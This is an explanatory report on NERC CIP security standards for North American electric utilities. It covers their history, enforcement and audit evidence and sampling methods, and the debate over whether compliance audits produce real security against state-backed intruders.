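# NERC CIP audits of electric utilities: checkbox compliance and real security

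## The grid, its regulators and the security standards

The NERC CIP standards are mandatory security rules for the companies and public bodies that own or run North America's high-voltage electricity grid. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, is the non-profit that writes and enforces the grid's reliability standards, and CIP stands for Critical Infrastructure Protection. Auditors check utilities against the rules, and a utility that breaks one can be fined. Critics say the audits produce documents more than defenses against government-backed hackers. Defenders say the rules gave many utilities a minimum of security they would otherwise lack. The dispute also bears on the newer problem of auditing whether AI developers protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

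### The grid and the computers that run it

Power stations, wind farms and solar plants generate electricity. Transformers raise its voltage to reduce energy loss over long distances, and transmission lines carry it across regions. Near towns, other transformers lower the voltage, and distribution lines carry the power to homes and businesses.

A broken distribution line cuts power to a neighborhood, but trouble on the transmission network can spread much further. Generators across half a continent turn in step on that network, and supply has to match demand from moment to moment. When a large line fails, its power shifts at once to neighboring lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn, a process engineers call a cascade. Federal reliability rules therefore concentrate on the Bulk Electric System (BES), which broadly covers transmission equipment that runs at 100 kilovolts or more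 and generation connected at that level. The rules exclude most local distribution.

Utilities run this equipment with operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical machinery. A control center collects readings from many substations every few seconds and sends commands back. In the substation, a protective relay (a small computer that measures the current on a line) opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second of a fault. Office IT handles email, billing and files. Staff can patch an office laptop overnight and restart it, and the main security concern is usually stolen data. But a relay has to work constantly, a badly tested update can trip a line, and an intruder who controls the relay can cut off power.

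OT also stays in service for decades, so much of it predates modern security features. In Order 919, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026), the US agency that approves NERC's standards, accepted that some devices still cannot meet some of the rules. A Midwestern utility forum had given satellite clocks and the panels that control electronic doors as examples. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Northwest, had warned that replacing old equipment at once could disrupt how it works with other systems. For some devices, it is therefore more useful for an auditor to ask what the utility did instead of adding a given protection than whether the device has it.

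### From the 2003 blackout to mandatory rules

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, after a blackout across the Northeast, and for decades its rules were voluntary. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut off. A software fault had disabled the alarms in the local utility's control room, and the operators did not understand what was happening until it was too late. The outages spread, cutting power to about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. A joint US-Canadian task force found that utilities had violated several of NERC's rules, and its first recommendation was to make such rules mandatory, with penalties.

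The 2003 blackout was an accident involving trees and power lines, not an attack. The security standards developed within a legal system designed for such accidents, but attackers can study the rules and look for ways around them.

The Energy Policy Act of August 8, 2005, added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under this section, an "Electric Reliability Organization" develops reliability standards, which the law expressly defines to include cybersecurity protection. FERC chooses the organization and reviews the standards it submits. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order the organization to address a particular matter, but it cannot write the text itself. Either body can enforce an approved standard. The section also bars any standard that would force a utility to build new lines or power plants. FERC set the rules for choosing the organization in February 2006 and certified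 NERC later that year.

In January 2008, FERC issued Order 706, which approved the first eight CIP standards and told NERC to change them. In November 2013, FERC approved version 5 in Order 791. FERC (2026), in a notice about the standards' paperwork burden, still described version 5 as the last major revision. Version 5 applies to BES Cyber Systems, which are groups of programmable devices whose failure or misuse could harm the Bulk Electric System within 15 minutes. Each system gets an impact rating. Large control centers rate high. Smaller control centers, ultra-high-voltage transmission, and large substations and power plants rate medium. Everything else rates low. Most requirements apply only to the high and medium tiers.

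### Who writes, approves and enforces the standards

The industry drafts and votes on its own rules. Once NERC's Standards Committee accepts a proposal, a team made up largely of utility staff writes a draft and posts it for comment, usually for 45 days. Utilities, large customers, government bodies and others then vote in separate segments, which NERC weights so that the segment with the most voters cannot pass a draft alone. A draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. If it falls short, the team revises it and submits it to another vote. A draft that passes goes to NERC's board, and then to FERC.

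Revising a standard can take years. In December 2022, after a rise in reports of physical attacks on substations, FERC ordered NERC to examine whether CIP-014, the physical security standard, was adequate. NERC's staff found that utilities were inconsistent in how they judged which substations were critical, and a drafting team began revising the standard to fix this. Its first version won 11.67% approval in mid-2024, according to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). The second won 47.37%, the third 57.27%, and the fourth 79.21% in May 2026. FERC approved the new standard, CIP-014-4, on September 10, 2026, with a deadline of October 1, 2028, according to *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), a note on the order by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. That deadline is nearly six years after FERC's first order.

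A direct order from FERC can speed up the drafting. In June 2025 FERC told NERC to widen CIP-015, a standard on detecting intruders inside a utility's network, and gave it until September 1, 2026. NERC reported that the first draft won 84.33% approval, and FERC approved the result in August 2026. The change was narrower than the one to CIP-014, which must have helped. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a briefing from the body that oversees utilities in Texas, says the change becomes binding on utilities on October 1, 2029.

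There is a case for letting the industry draft the standards, because its engineers know which rules would break something. But it also lets the regulated companies delay a rule for years, and NERC itself now wants a faster process. Mitchell (2026), in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, describes a plan for twice-yearly reviews of priorities, pools of outside experts, simpler ballots and an expedited route for urgent rules. NERC scheduled a vote on the new procedures for October 2026 and intends to take the wider package to its board in spring 2027.

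FERC can demand further work from NERC even when it approves a standard. Order 919, from March 2026, approved 11 revised standards that let utilities use virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several software-defined computers. NERC had also proposed letting utilities excuse a device from certain requirements "per system capability", on their own judgment and without having to report it. Audits would catch some of these exceptions, but FERC did not think that was enough. It kept the phrase but directed NERC to set criteria for its use, make utilities report each exception and the protection they used instead, and send FERC anonymized totals every year.

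NERC delegates audits and first-line enforcement to six Regional Entities:

- Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), for the upper Midwest, the Plains and part of central Canada
- Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC), for New York, New England and eastern Canada
- ReliabilityFirst (RF), for the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic states
- SERC Reliability Corporation (SERC), for the Southeast
- Texas Reliability Entity (Texas RE), for most of Texas
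- Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), for the West

The organizations they oversee are called "registered entities", and FERC counted 1,492 of them in the United States in June 2025. FERC has also led a few audits itself every year since fiscal 2016, with NERC and regional staff taking part, according to its *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). The report for fiscal 2025 covers "several" utilities and names none of them.

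FERC has no authority in Canada, where provinces adopt the standards under their own laws. In Nova Scotia, for example, the provincial energy regulator approves them and NPCC monitors compliance.

### The standards in force

Thirteen CIP standards were enforceable in late 2026, and FERC had approved a fourteenth that was not yet enforceable. The number after the second hyphen in a standard's name is its version.

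| Standard | What a utility must do |
|---|---|
| CIP-002-5.1a | Identify its BES Cyber Systems and rate their impact high, medium or low |
| CIP-003-9 | Put a senior manager in charge, keep security policies and protect low-impact systems |
| CIP-004-7 | Train staff, check their backgrounds and control who has access |
| CIP-005-7 | Draw an electronic security perimeter, a logical border around the network, and control traffic across it |
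| CIP-006-6 | Restrict and record physical entry to the places that house the systems |
| CIP-007-6 | Manage patches, open ports, malicious code, passwords and event logs |
| CIP-008-6 | Plan for cyber incidents, rehearse the plan and report incidents |
| CIP-009-6 | Keep backups and test plans for recovery |
| CIP-010-4 | Record how systems are set up, control changes and look for weaknesses |
| CIP-011-3 | Protect sensitive information about the systems |
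| CIP-012-2 | Protect real-time data that passes between control centers |
| CIP-013-2 | Manage security risks that come from suppliers |
| CIP-014-3 | Find the substations whose loss could start a cascade, and protect them from physical attack |
| CIP-015-1 (not yet enforceable) | Watch traffic inside the trusted network for signs of an intruder |

Two of these versions are new. CIP-003-9 became enforceable on April 1, 2026, according to Texas RE's schedule (2025), and CIP-012-2 on July 1. Coyne lists replacements for CIP-002 through CIP-011 and for CIP-013, all due to take effect on July 1, 2028, and gives October 1, 2028, as the start date for CIP-015-1. Utilities can adopt the virtualization rules early by notifying their Regional Entity.

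FERC describes the standards as "results-based", meaning that they set an objective and leave the choice of technology to the utility. Much of the text fits that description, but some requirements set fixed deadlines. CIP-007 requires a utility to check for new security patches at least every 35 days, and CIP-004 requires it to cut off a departing employee's remote access within 24 hours. An auditor can check deadlines like these against dated records, but it is much harder to tell from a file whether a utility's plan for handling supplier risk is any good.

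### From a violation to a penalty

FERC or NERC can impose fines of up to $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*, the government's online edition of the rule. Congress set the limit at $1 million in 2005, and FERC adjusts it for inflation. The current figure dates from January 2025. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown kept statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a White House budget office memo. In theory, a single violation lasting 100 days could cost a utility more than $158 million, but actual fines are far lower, and most violations result in no fine.

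In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a utility reviewing its user accounts in June finds that a contractor who left in March can still log in to a control center's systems from outside. The utility sends its Regional Entity a self-report saying it may have violated CIP-004. The later steps would be much the same if an auditor had found the account first. The utility closes the account and fixes the step in its process that failed. Regional staff ask how long the access lasted, what the contractor could have reached and whether anyone used the account, then rate the risk. If they judge it minimal, they can record the lapse as a compliance exception, which carries no penalty. For a more serious lapse, the Regional Entity and the utility usually negotiate a settlement. NERC reviews the settlement and files a Notice of Penalty with FERC. The penalty can take effect on the 31st day after that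 filing, unless FERC decides to review it or the utility requests a review.

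## Four views of what the audits achieve

People who work on grid security disagree about whether the audits mostly encourage utilities to fix security problems or to document them. A utility that finds a contractor's forgotten login, closes it and writes up the lapse has done both. Opinions fall into four broad groups, though several prominent people belong to more than one.

### The audits reward paper

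Joe Weiss, an engineer who specializes in industrial control systems, has criticized the CIP standards for most of their history, though he does not object to regulation itself. In October 2007, three months before FERC approved the first standards, he told a House subcommittee that "appropriate regulations" were needed, as the trade magazine Control reported in *Control Systems Cyber Security Expert Testifies before Congress* (2007).

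Weiss complained that a utility can pass an audit and still be easy to attack. In *Compliance and security* (2009), a column for Control, he described a utility that wanted to know how vulnerable its systems were. It had hired respected consultants to assess it against the CIP standards, assuming that compliance meant security. The early standards let each utility decide, through its own risk assessment, which assets were "critical", so a utility could exclude every power plant and substation it owned. They also left out "non-routable" communications, such as old serial links, which carry no network addresses. Weiss thought these might make up 75–80% of a utility's control-system communications.

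Weiss also recalled an industry event at which someone asked a NERC representative whether a utility could comply with CIP and still be fined for breaking the reliability rules. The representative said yes. A utility complied if it put security policies in place, whether or not they were appropriate, but could be fined if those policies caused a failure on the grid.

Weiss went further and argued that pursuing compliance can do harm. Vague rules and large potential fines gave utilities a reason to keep equipment out of scope. According to him, some power plants stopped offering "black start" service, the ability to start up without outside power, which operators need to restart the grid after a blackout. Many utilities unplugged network connections. In *The NERC CIP Process Is Making the Grid Less Reliable*, he wrote that some large utilities were demanding anti-malware software on protective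 relays, even though it would make the relays work less well. They wanted to avoid applying for an exception for devices that could not meet the rule.

Later versions of the standards replaced the utilities' own risk assessments with fixed "bright-line" criteria, so part of the 2009 complaint is out of date. Weiss disliked the new criteria too. "Cyber is a communication not size problem," he wrote in *The NERC CIP process is broken and is not likely to be fixable*. An attacker can use a small, connected site to reach a large one. In *Who is the greater threat to reliability of the electric grid*, he recommended, among other remedies, that engineers who understand the electric system be trained as auditors and that utilities no longer be punished for doing more than the rules require.

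Many practitioners share the milder half of this view, that compliance does not guarantee security. A 2012 post on the blog Smart Grid Security quoted a compliance manual that told utilities to keep a documented process and at least one other record for each requirement, such as a visitor log or the attendance sheet from an incident drill. An attendance sheet proves that people came, but it is little evidence that they could handle an incident. The blogger still thought the standards were necessary until most utilities did the same work unprompted. Michiko Sell, a compliance specialist at the services firm NAES, warned in *CIP Compliance vs. True Security* that utilities too often believe compliance fully protects them. According to RTO Insider's *CIP* (2026), speakers made a similar point at a 2026 workshop hosted by Texas RE, itself an auditing body. Hardly anyone now claims that compliance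 equals security, but Weiss's claim that compliance can reduce security is more contentious.

### The standards built a floor

In *Reader feedback*, a comment in Control, Steve Applegate (2015) called Weiss naive. Applegate had "visited" (his quotation marks) 56 utilities and other registered entities. He agreed that all of them gamed the system, but wrote that every one was far more secure after the standards forced it to spend money and take the threat seriously. In the mid-2000s, he wrote, almost nothing was in place, and people browsed the web on operators' control screens.

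This is one man's recollection, unsupported by measurements, and his estimate that the grid had become 1,000 times more secure is plainly rhetorical. But 56 organizations is a wide sample, and he volunteered the point about gaming. His argument is also about what would have happened without a mandate. Many utilities might never have spent money on security, just as voluntary reliability rules failed to keep trees off power lines in 2003. A security manager who can point to a possible fine has a better chance of getting a budget.

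NERC and the industry describe the standards in similar terms. Michael Ball, who runs NERC's threat-sharing center, the E-ISAC, told a House subcommittee in *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* (2025) that the standards provide a "common, universal foundation" but need threat information alongside them because the threats keep changing. A FERC official quoted by HSToday also called the standards a foundation and said further measures "can and should be taken". Scott Aaronson (2026) of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, listed mandatory standards as one of three main components of the industry's defense. Adrienne Lotto (2026), speaking for publicly owned utilities, defended the industry's role in drafting the standards, which she said keeps them "technically sound, fair, and balanced". NERC and the utilities helped create these rules, so their praise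 is weak evidence by itself.

Robert M. Lee's testimony carries more weight because he also has serious criticisms of the rules. Lee worked at the National Security Agency and now heads Dragos, which sells security software for industrial networks. In *The Industrial Cyber Threat Landscape*, Lee (2018) told a Senate committee it was "undeniable" that efforts to comply had made North America's bulk grid the best defended in the world. He also knew of small electric cooperatives, water utilities, gas pipelines and wind farms where nobody had attempted even the basics. CIP doesn't cover water utilities or gas pipelines, and it places few or no requirements on the smallest electric utilities. The contrast is consistent with the mandate having improved security, although large utilities also have more money.

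### Weiss and Alrich

In January 2015, the consultant Tom Alrich published a long reply to Weiss, who had just argued that the standards were making the grid neither more secure nor more reliable. Weiss drew partly on *Effect of NERC CIP Standards on BES Reliability* (2014), a doctoral thesis in which Marlene Ladendorff gathered the opinions of cybersecurity professionals in the energy industry.

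Alrich's main objection was that Weiss criticized the standards for opposite faults. Weiss complained that utilities had removed network connections to escape the rules, but also that the rules would push utilities to connect substations to outside networks. He said some utilities would rather pay a fine than comply, while others complied so zealously that they damaged their own relays. He also called the impact criteria a "road map" for attackers because they reveal both the most important sites and the least protected ones. Alrich replied that a map pointing to every site on the grid would give attackers little guidance.

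The contradictions are weaker than Alrich suggested. The utilities that removed connections were responding to early versions of the standards, while the worry about new connections seems to have concerned version 5. One utility can ignore a rule while another follows it too literally. A site's light protection can itself attract an attacker. Alrich made a stronger case in noting that the criteria name no individual sites and that version 5 does not require anti-malware software on devices that cannot run it.

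Weiss claimed, without support, that four major cyber-related outages had already hit the United States and that full use of the standards would have prevented none of them. Alrich had never heard of the outages and asked for details. He also pointed out that the standards exclude local distribution because of limits on FERC's authority, which only Congress can change.

One disagreement concerned an exercise that a utility's compliance group had canceled. According to the thesis, the group feared that the exercise would reveal a weakness, which the utility might then have to report. Alrich had not heard of such a case but thought it plausible. He called the strategy shortsighted, because a utility fares much worse when an auditor finds a violation that the utility failed to report. He also argued that any law with a duty to report gives people some reason not to look for problems, and gave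 the example of a taxpayer who suspects an error in an old return. This is a fair argument against singling out CIP, but utilities still have a reason not to look for weaknesses.

Alrich, who had often complained about version 5 of the standards himself, conceded that some utilities had torn out network cable to avoid the rules, although he believed many more had only postponed new connections. He also agreed that the standards were too prescriptive after reading about a utility that spent six months persuading NERC staff not to make it remove an unusually good network defense.

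Alrich defends what the standards have achieved but remains a critic, and he shares some of Weiss's frustration with paperwork. In a later post, *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, he wrote that utilities with high- or medium-impact systems effectively cannot use the cloud for three important activities, because they could not prove compliance with many of the requirements. Few utilities join such arguments in public. Alrich (2014) thought that, as regulated companies, they preferred to take unfair criticism quietly and avoid controversy.

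### Too narrow, too soft and too secret

Michael Mabee, who campaigns for the release of violators' names, thinks mandatory standards could work if regulators enforced them properly. In *Duke Energy Notice of Penalty Docket Shut Down!* (2019), he asked why a utility would pay to fix serious problems when it could expect a private settlement, a trivial fine and anonymity. He objected that regulators had settled even with companies that official filings described as "uncooperative". He argued that the public, Congress and state regulators need the names and settlement terms to judge whether the system works.

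Frank Gaffney, one of the national security campaigners who petitioned FERC for better reporting of cyber incidents, made the same case to the agency. Gaffney (2019) called the hiding of names an "overwhelming contributor to the lack of urgency" about security. In the white paper *Security in the North American Grid: A Nation at Risk*, George Cotter (2015) questioned whether regulators could enforce some of version 5's wording at all.

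The complaint about coverage has support inside NERC. Discussing NERC's 2026 roadmap for the standards, vice president Soo Jin Kim said the grid is changing faster than their "scope and cadence", according to the American Public Power Association. Weiss agrees that the coverage is too narrow. One of his examples is process sensors, which measure physical conditions such as temperature and pressure. They fall outside the standards because they use non-routable links. FERC and NERC representatives acknowledged at a March 2025 workshop that this needed to change, according to Energy Central's *FERC and NERC discussions include process sensors NERC CIP cyber assets*.

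Weiss and Mabee, however, disagree sharply about enforcement. Mabee thinks utilities have too little to fear from a violation, while Weiss thinks fear of violations drives them to keep equipment out of the rules' scope. If both are partly right, larger fines would push some utilities to fix their problems and others to work harder at keeping equipment out of scope.

### The wrong tool against state intruders

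Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a federal laboratory that tests attacks on power equipment, first consider the attacker. Sam Chanoski (2023), an expert there, told a House subcommittee that risk combines the likelihood of an attack, which depends on the threat and the target's vulnerabilities, with its consequence. He said that most risks come to pass given enough time. Government hackers have time and look for weaknesses deliberately. A utility that cannot count on keeping them out can still limit the damage they can do.

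The laboratory's method for doing this is consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, or CCE. Andy Bochman of the laboratory wrote a book about it, which OODA Loop's *Andy Bochman on Countering Cyber Sabotage* (2023) presented as a guide to defending against "top-tier cyber adversaries". An earlier talk by Bochman and Noyes (2018) had the title *Better Security Lies Beyond Hope and Cyber Hygiene*. "Hygiene" is the field's word for routine work such as patching and managing passwords, which takes up much of the CIP standards. As Idaho National Laboratory describes the method, an organization:

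1. looks for the events that would do the most damage to its own operations;
2. identifies the devices and components that make those events possible;
3. works out specific, plausible ways for an attacker to manipulate the devices;
4. adds protections, along with tripwires that would reveal an attack.

Suppose a utility decides that the worst thing it could lose is a large transformer that would take two years to replace. Its engineers find that an intruder on the network could switch off the cooling fans and disable the relay that should disconnect the transformer when it overheats. They wire a simple heat-activated switch directly to the circuit breaker, where no network command can reach it. An intruder may still get into the network, but can no longer destroy the transformer this way. The switch doesn't change the utility's patching records, and it might not change the result of the next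 audit.

The laboratory's staff do not present this as opposition to audits. In *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure*, Zachary Tudor (2025) warned Congress that foreign states were already inside American systems and preparing to disrupt them. He promoted CCE, equipment testing and large exercises that prepare utilities to defend energy systems together. None of his recommendations concerned the CIP standards. In an Energy Central post, *Now I understand the useful purpose of Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE)*, a former doubter explained the method's value starting from CIP-002 and its 15-minute test.

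Lee argues more directly that audits cannot stop a determined attacker, though he credits the standards with a great deal. In 2018 he told senators that the threat is a human adversary and that "we cannot regulate them away". He had helped investigate the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The intruders learned how the control systems worked, then cut the power using the systems' normal functions. They used no software flaws in the industrial networks to do this, so patching would not have stopped that step. Dragos had also found that 64% of the patches for industrial flaws released in 2017 removed no risk, because the components were insecure by design.

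Lee had seen a "check-box" mentality develop at heavily regulated companies. Some utilities wanted to install monitoring tools such as his but held back in case the next rule made the investment useless. He said a rare few were worse off because compliance had taken resources from security work they were already doing. He asked for a three-to-four-year pause in new CIP rules. If Congress would not accept that, he wanted rules that required utilities to build programs, such as one for threat intelligence, but let them decide the details.

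Lee has since warmed to regulation. In *Addressing Cybersecurity Risks to the Critical Parts of the United States' Energy Infrastructure* (2023), he praised the way FERC sets a goal and NERC's industry committees work out how to reach it. He also backed cyber-informed engineering, while insisting that utilities must detect and respond to intruders as well as keep them out. Testifying to the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2025, he called CIP-015-1, the rule on monitoring inside the network, a "landmark regulation". Lee's company, Dragos, sells that kind of monitoring. In *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, an article on the rule's successor, Dragos says that only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed had adequate monitoring and calls this "the compliance case in a single number". Lee's commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence on how well monitoring works, though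 it does not make him wrong about Ukraine.

People who doubt that audits can stop state intruders disagree about what would. *What are the unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* (2025), a post on Energy Central, criticized the hearing at which Lee spoke because it dwelt on networks. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, used networks only to reach its target and did its damage by manipulating physical processes. By that reasoning, engineering should be funded before monitoring.

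### Where the views part

An Idaho National Laboratory researcher asked, in *The effect of the NERC CIP standards*, an article for The ICER Chronicle, whether data or only speculation supported the belief that the standards had made the grid safer. Much of the dispute comes down to narrower questions, and evidence exists on most of them:

- Can auditors tell a defense that works from one that is merely well documented?
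- Do auditors in different regions apply the same rule in the same way?
- Do the standards cover the systems that an attacker would actually use?
- Does self-reporting bring problems to light, or does it give utilities a reason not to look?
- Are the fines too small and too secret to change how utilities behave?
- Can a mandatory standard get utilities to find intruders who are already inside their networks?
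- How have state hackers entered American utilities, and would compliance have stopped them?
- Do utilities report so few incidents because attacks fail, or because nobody notices them?
- Do exercises and threat sharing achieve things that audits cannot?
- Does compliance work take people and money away from security, or did it bring them there in the first place?

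## How auditors gather and judge evidence

CIP auditors mostly examine records, although they also interview staff, watch demonstrations and visit a few sites. How likely they are to tell a working defense from one that is only well documented depends on which records they request, how many devices they check and how often they inspect the equipment itself.

### Choosing what to audit

Auditors do not check every requirement at every utility. The Regional Entity first assesses a utility's "inherent risk", which depends on what the utility owns, where the equipment is, how it connects to its neighbors and how well it has complied before. Staff may also review the utility's internal controls, meaning the checks it runs on its own work, such as an automatic alert when a patch review is overdue. Under NERC's *ERO Enterprise Guide*, regional staff use the risk assessment and any review of controls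 to write a Compliance Oversight Plan for each utility.

That plan shapes the scope and timing of audits. NERC's Rules of Procedure require an audit at least every three years for the organizations that operate the grid in real time. Other utilities can go longer between audits if regional staff judge the risk to be low.

NERC also publishes a list of national priorities every year. Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP Update* describes weighing those priorities against each utility's risks and performance. The 2027 list, released on November 1, 2026, covers security, grid transformation, facility ratings (how much power equipment can safely carry), extreme weather and operators' communications.

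According to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*, the security heading combines three headings from 2026: remote connections, supply chains and physical security. The CIP requirements under it include those on impact ratings, low-impact protections, network perimeters, remote access, physical entry, patching, configuration changes and supplier risk. NERC dropped CIP-012, which protects data links between control centers, and added language on companies that control many generators from one place and on grid information stored in the cloud. From CIP-010, NERC listed the requirement on configuration changes but not the one on vulnerability assessments, which is the closest the standards come to a technical test.

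Regional Entities tailor each audit and do not have to cover the whole list. But utilities can read the list too, and a compliance manager with limited time will prepare for the listed requirements first.

### The notice and the request for records

ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Evidence Request Tool Tips and Reminders* (2023) describes a notice sent 90 days before the audit, after which the utility has 10 business days to fill in lists of everything the auditors might want to sample.

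Those lists go into the Evidence Request Tool, a large spreadsheet that all six regions share. Each region used to write its own requests, which was harder for utilities that operated in several regions. NERC released version 10 on February 6, 2026 (Weishaar, 2026, *CIP Evidence Request Tool v10.0 Released*). Auditors at WECC, the western region, planned to use it for audits from mid-June, according to WECC's *Reliability & Security Oversight Update* (2026). The new version has fields for virtual machines, in preparation for the virtualization standards.

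NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) sets out two rounds of requests. In Level 1, the utility submits its programs and procedures and lists its devices, network perimeters, staff, purchases and incidents. For each device, it gives the type, impact rating and network address, and states whether anyone can reach the device from outside the perimeter. The auditors then pick items from the lists, and in Level 2 the utility submits detailed evidence for those items only, such as a sampled employee's training record and access approval.

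The utility also fills in a Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet for each standard. For every requirement, it explains in its own words how it complies, then lists the supporting documents with page numbers. The auditors record what they reviewed and what they concluded.

With three months to prepare, a utility can close unused accounts and update its network diagrams before auditors arrive. But it cannot honestly produce last year's patch reviews if nobody did them, so auditing records over a period can reveal lapses that a single-day inspection would miss. This advantage is smaller for logs because the standards let utilities discard some of them after 90 days, so an auditor who comes every three years may see only the last few months of those logs.

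### When evidence is good enough

NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Manual* (2020) adopts the US government's auditing standards as its framework. These standards require auditors to have "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for their conclusions, meaning enough evidence that is relevant, valid and reliable. The standards generally treat evidence that auditors inspect or observe themselves as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty, and the manual leaves much to their professional judgment.

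NERC's advice to utilities is more about paperwork. Under the heading "Quality of Evidence", its user guide lists letterhead, structure, approvals and change history. These features help an auditor confirm that a procedure is genuine and was in force on a given date, but a procedure can have all four and still be useless.

The worksheets are more demanding than that list suggests. For most protections for low-impact systems, a 2024 draft of NERC's *Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* for a later version of CIP-003 requires auditors to verify that the utility documented a plan, carried it out and achieved its security objective. For network access, auditors are also supposed to assess whether the plan is effective, and the utility needs a "technically sound explanation" for the connections it allows. This answers part of the complaint Joe Weiss reported in 2009, that a utility could comply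 with any policy, however inappropriate.

However, some of the acceptable evidence is weak. One objective is to keep staff aware of good security practice, and the examples of evidence include e-mails and posters, which do little to show that anyone read them. The examples for network access are better because they include lists of the addresses and services that a firewall lets through. An auditor who understands firewalls can spot an unneeded opening in such a list without attacking anything. So an audit of records can find real weaknesses, provided the records come from the equipment and the auditor knows how to read them.

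### How much a sample can miss

CIP-007's patching rule applies to high- and medium-impact systems. A utility must check for new patches every 35 days. Within 35 days of each check, it must install each applicable patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk another way, such as blocking the vulnerable service until the next planned outage.

If a vendor releases a patch the day after a utility checks for updates, the utility can leave the flaw open to attack for about 70 days and still comply, or longer if it has a plan. The delay gives engineers time to test updates.

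NERC's *ERO Sampling Handbook* (2015) described how auditors could test an earlier version of the patching rule. They would obtain the utility's device list, choose devices with a random number generator and request each device's patch records. The handbook recommended checking every item in a group of nine or fewer, 29 items in a group of 101 to 1,000, and 33 in anything larger. Auditors could check more or fewer if they wrote down why. NERC has since moved its sampling guidance into the auditors' manual.

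Suppose a utility has 1,000 devices, and 10 of them have neither the patch nor a plan. An auditor picks 30 devices at random. The chance that the first bad device is outside the sample is 970/1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 969/999, and so on through the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 74% chance of missing all of them, so the auditor has a 26% chance of finding at least one. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check about 260 devices.

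| How the auditor chooses devices | Chance of finding at least one bad device |
|---|---|
| 30 at random from all 1,000 | 26% |
| 100 at random from all 1,000 | 65% |
| 260 at random from all 1,000 | 95% |
| 30 at random from a risky group of 100 that contains 8 of the 10 | 95% |
| 30 at random from a group of 100 that contains none of the 10 | 0% |

NERC designed the sample sizes in its handbook to give a rough estimate of how often a utility fails, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 10 percentage points. If all 29 devices in a sample have good records, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 100 of the 1,000 are bad. That is useful for judging whether a patching program works in general, but it does not rule out the one reachable bad device that an intruder needs.

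Small samples are much better at finding systematic failures than isolated ones. If a utility forgot to track patches from a vendor that made 200 of its devices, a random sample of 30 would almost certainly include at least one of them. Finding one failure tends to expose others, because the utility then has to work out how far the problem extends.

Choosing the sample by risk can greatly improve the odds of finding a bad device. Suppose the auditor suspects 100 older devices that a contractor maintains, and 8 of the 10 bad ones are among them. A sample of 30 from that group has a 95% chance of including at least one, about the same as checking 260 devices at random. But if the auditor suspects the wrong group, the sample may have no chance of including a bad device. The handbook also warns that the auditor can't use the result to estimate the failure rate across the utility. The sensible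 approach is to use a random sample to judge the program and a targeted one to look for the devices an attacker would want.

Both methods depend on the utility's list. A modem in a substation cannot be sampled if nobody listed it. Under the handbook, auditors therefore check the list for completeness before sampling from it. The problem is worse for low-impact systems, because CIP-003 does not require an inventory of them.

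Sampling makes more sense for files that people have to read than for data that software can collect. If a utility's software can report the patch level of every device, auditors could ask for the full report and use a sample to check that the software is right. Many older relays cannot report to such software, so auditors would still need to look at some records by hand.

### Interviews, visits and findings

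The Regional Entity can audit a utility on site or remotely, or do a narrower "spot check". Texas RE (2024), a presentation on the region's audit approach, lists follow-up questions and a review of internal controls as well as evidence submissions and sampling requests.

An interview can show whether staff know the procedure that the utility submitted. If an engineer describes a different process for approving firewall changes, the auditor has a reason to look further. A demonstration provides better evidence than an interview. The auditor can ask a technician to open the firewall's settings and compare them with the list the utility sent, or to show that a former employee's account no longer works.

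Auditors can visit only a few sites. Under the 2015 handbook, they would visit at most four at a utility with five or more, and could visit fewer if travel or time was limited. They chose the sites by judgment, then could sample the equipment at each one at random. At a utility with 200 substations, auditors might therefore visit 2% of them.

For each requirement, the auditors report either no finding or a potential noncompliance, which goes into the enforcement process. "No finding" means they saw no violation in the evidence they reviewed. The worksheet also has space for areas of concern, recommendations and positive observations. An auditor can use this space to point out poor security that breaks no rule, but the utility faces no penalty for ignoring the advice.

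### Vulnerability assessments

CIP-010 requires utilities to assess their high- and medium-impact systems for weaknesses at least every 15 months. The assessment can be "paper or active". In a paper assessment, staff review network diagrams, device settings and lists of known flaws. In an active one, they use tools to identify the devices on the network and the services they offer.

A utility whose systems all rate medium impact can do every assessment on paper. For high-impact systems, utilities must actively assess the system at least every 36 months where technically feasible, either on a test system that resembles the real one or carefully on the real one. They must also actively assess most new devices before connecting them to high-impact systems. After any assessment, at either impact level, the utility must record the results and write a dated plan to address the weaknesses.

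The quality of an active assessment also varies. In 2021, FERC staff advised but did not require utilities to add "credential-based scans", according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *FERC Staff Provides Lessons Learned from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits*. In such a scan, the tool logs in to each device and can list its software and missing patches. Without a login, it detects only what the device exposes to the network.

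A utility can pass every CIP audit without an adversarial test, in which skilled testers try to break in as an attacker would, because none of the CIP standards requires one. A scan can find a weak password on one machine and an unnecessary connection on another, while a tester would try to use the password to reach the connection, and then the connection to reach a relay.

The standards leave out adversarial testing entirely, and the risk to equipment doesn't explain why. Even a routine scan can crash old control equipment, but utilities could use a test system, as CIP-010 already allows for active assessments. Against a state intruder who combines several small weaknesses, this omission is a bigger gap than the size of the patching samples.

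### What FERC's own audits have found

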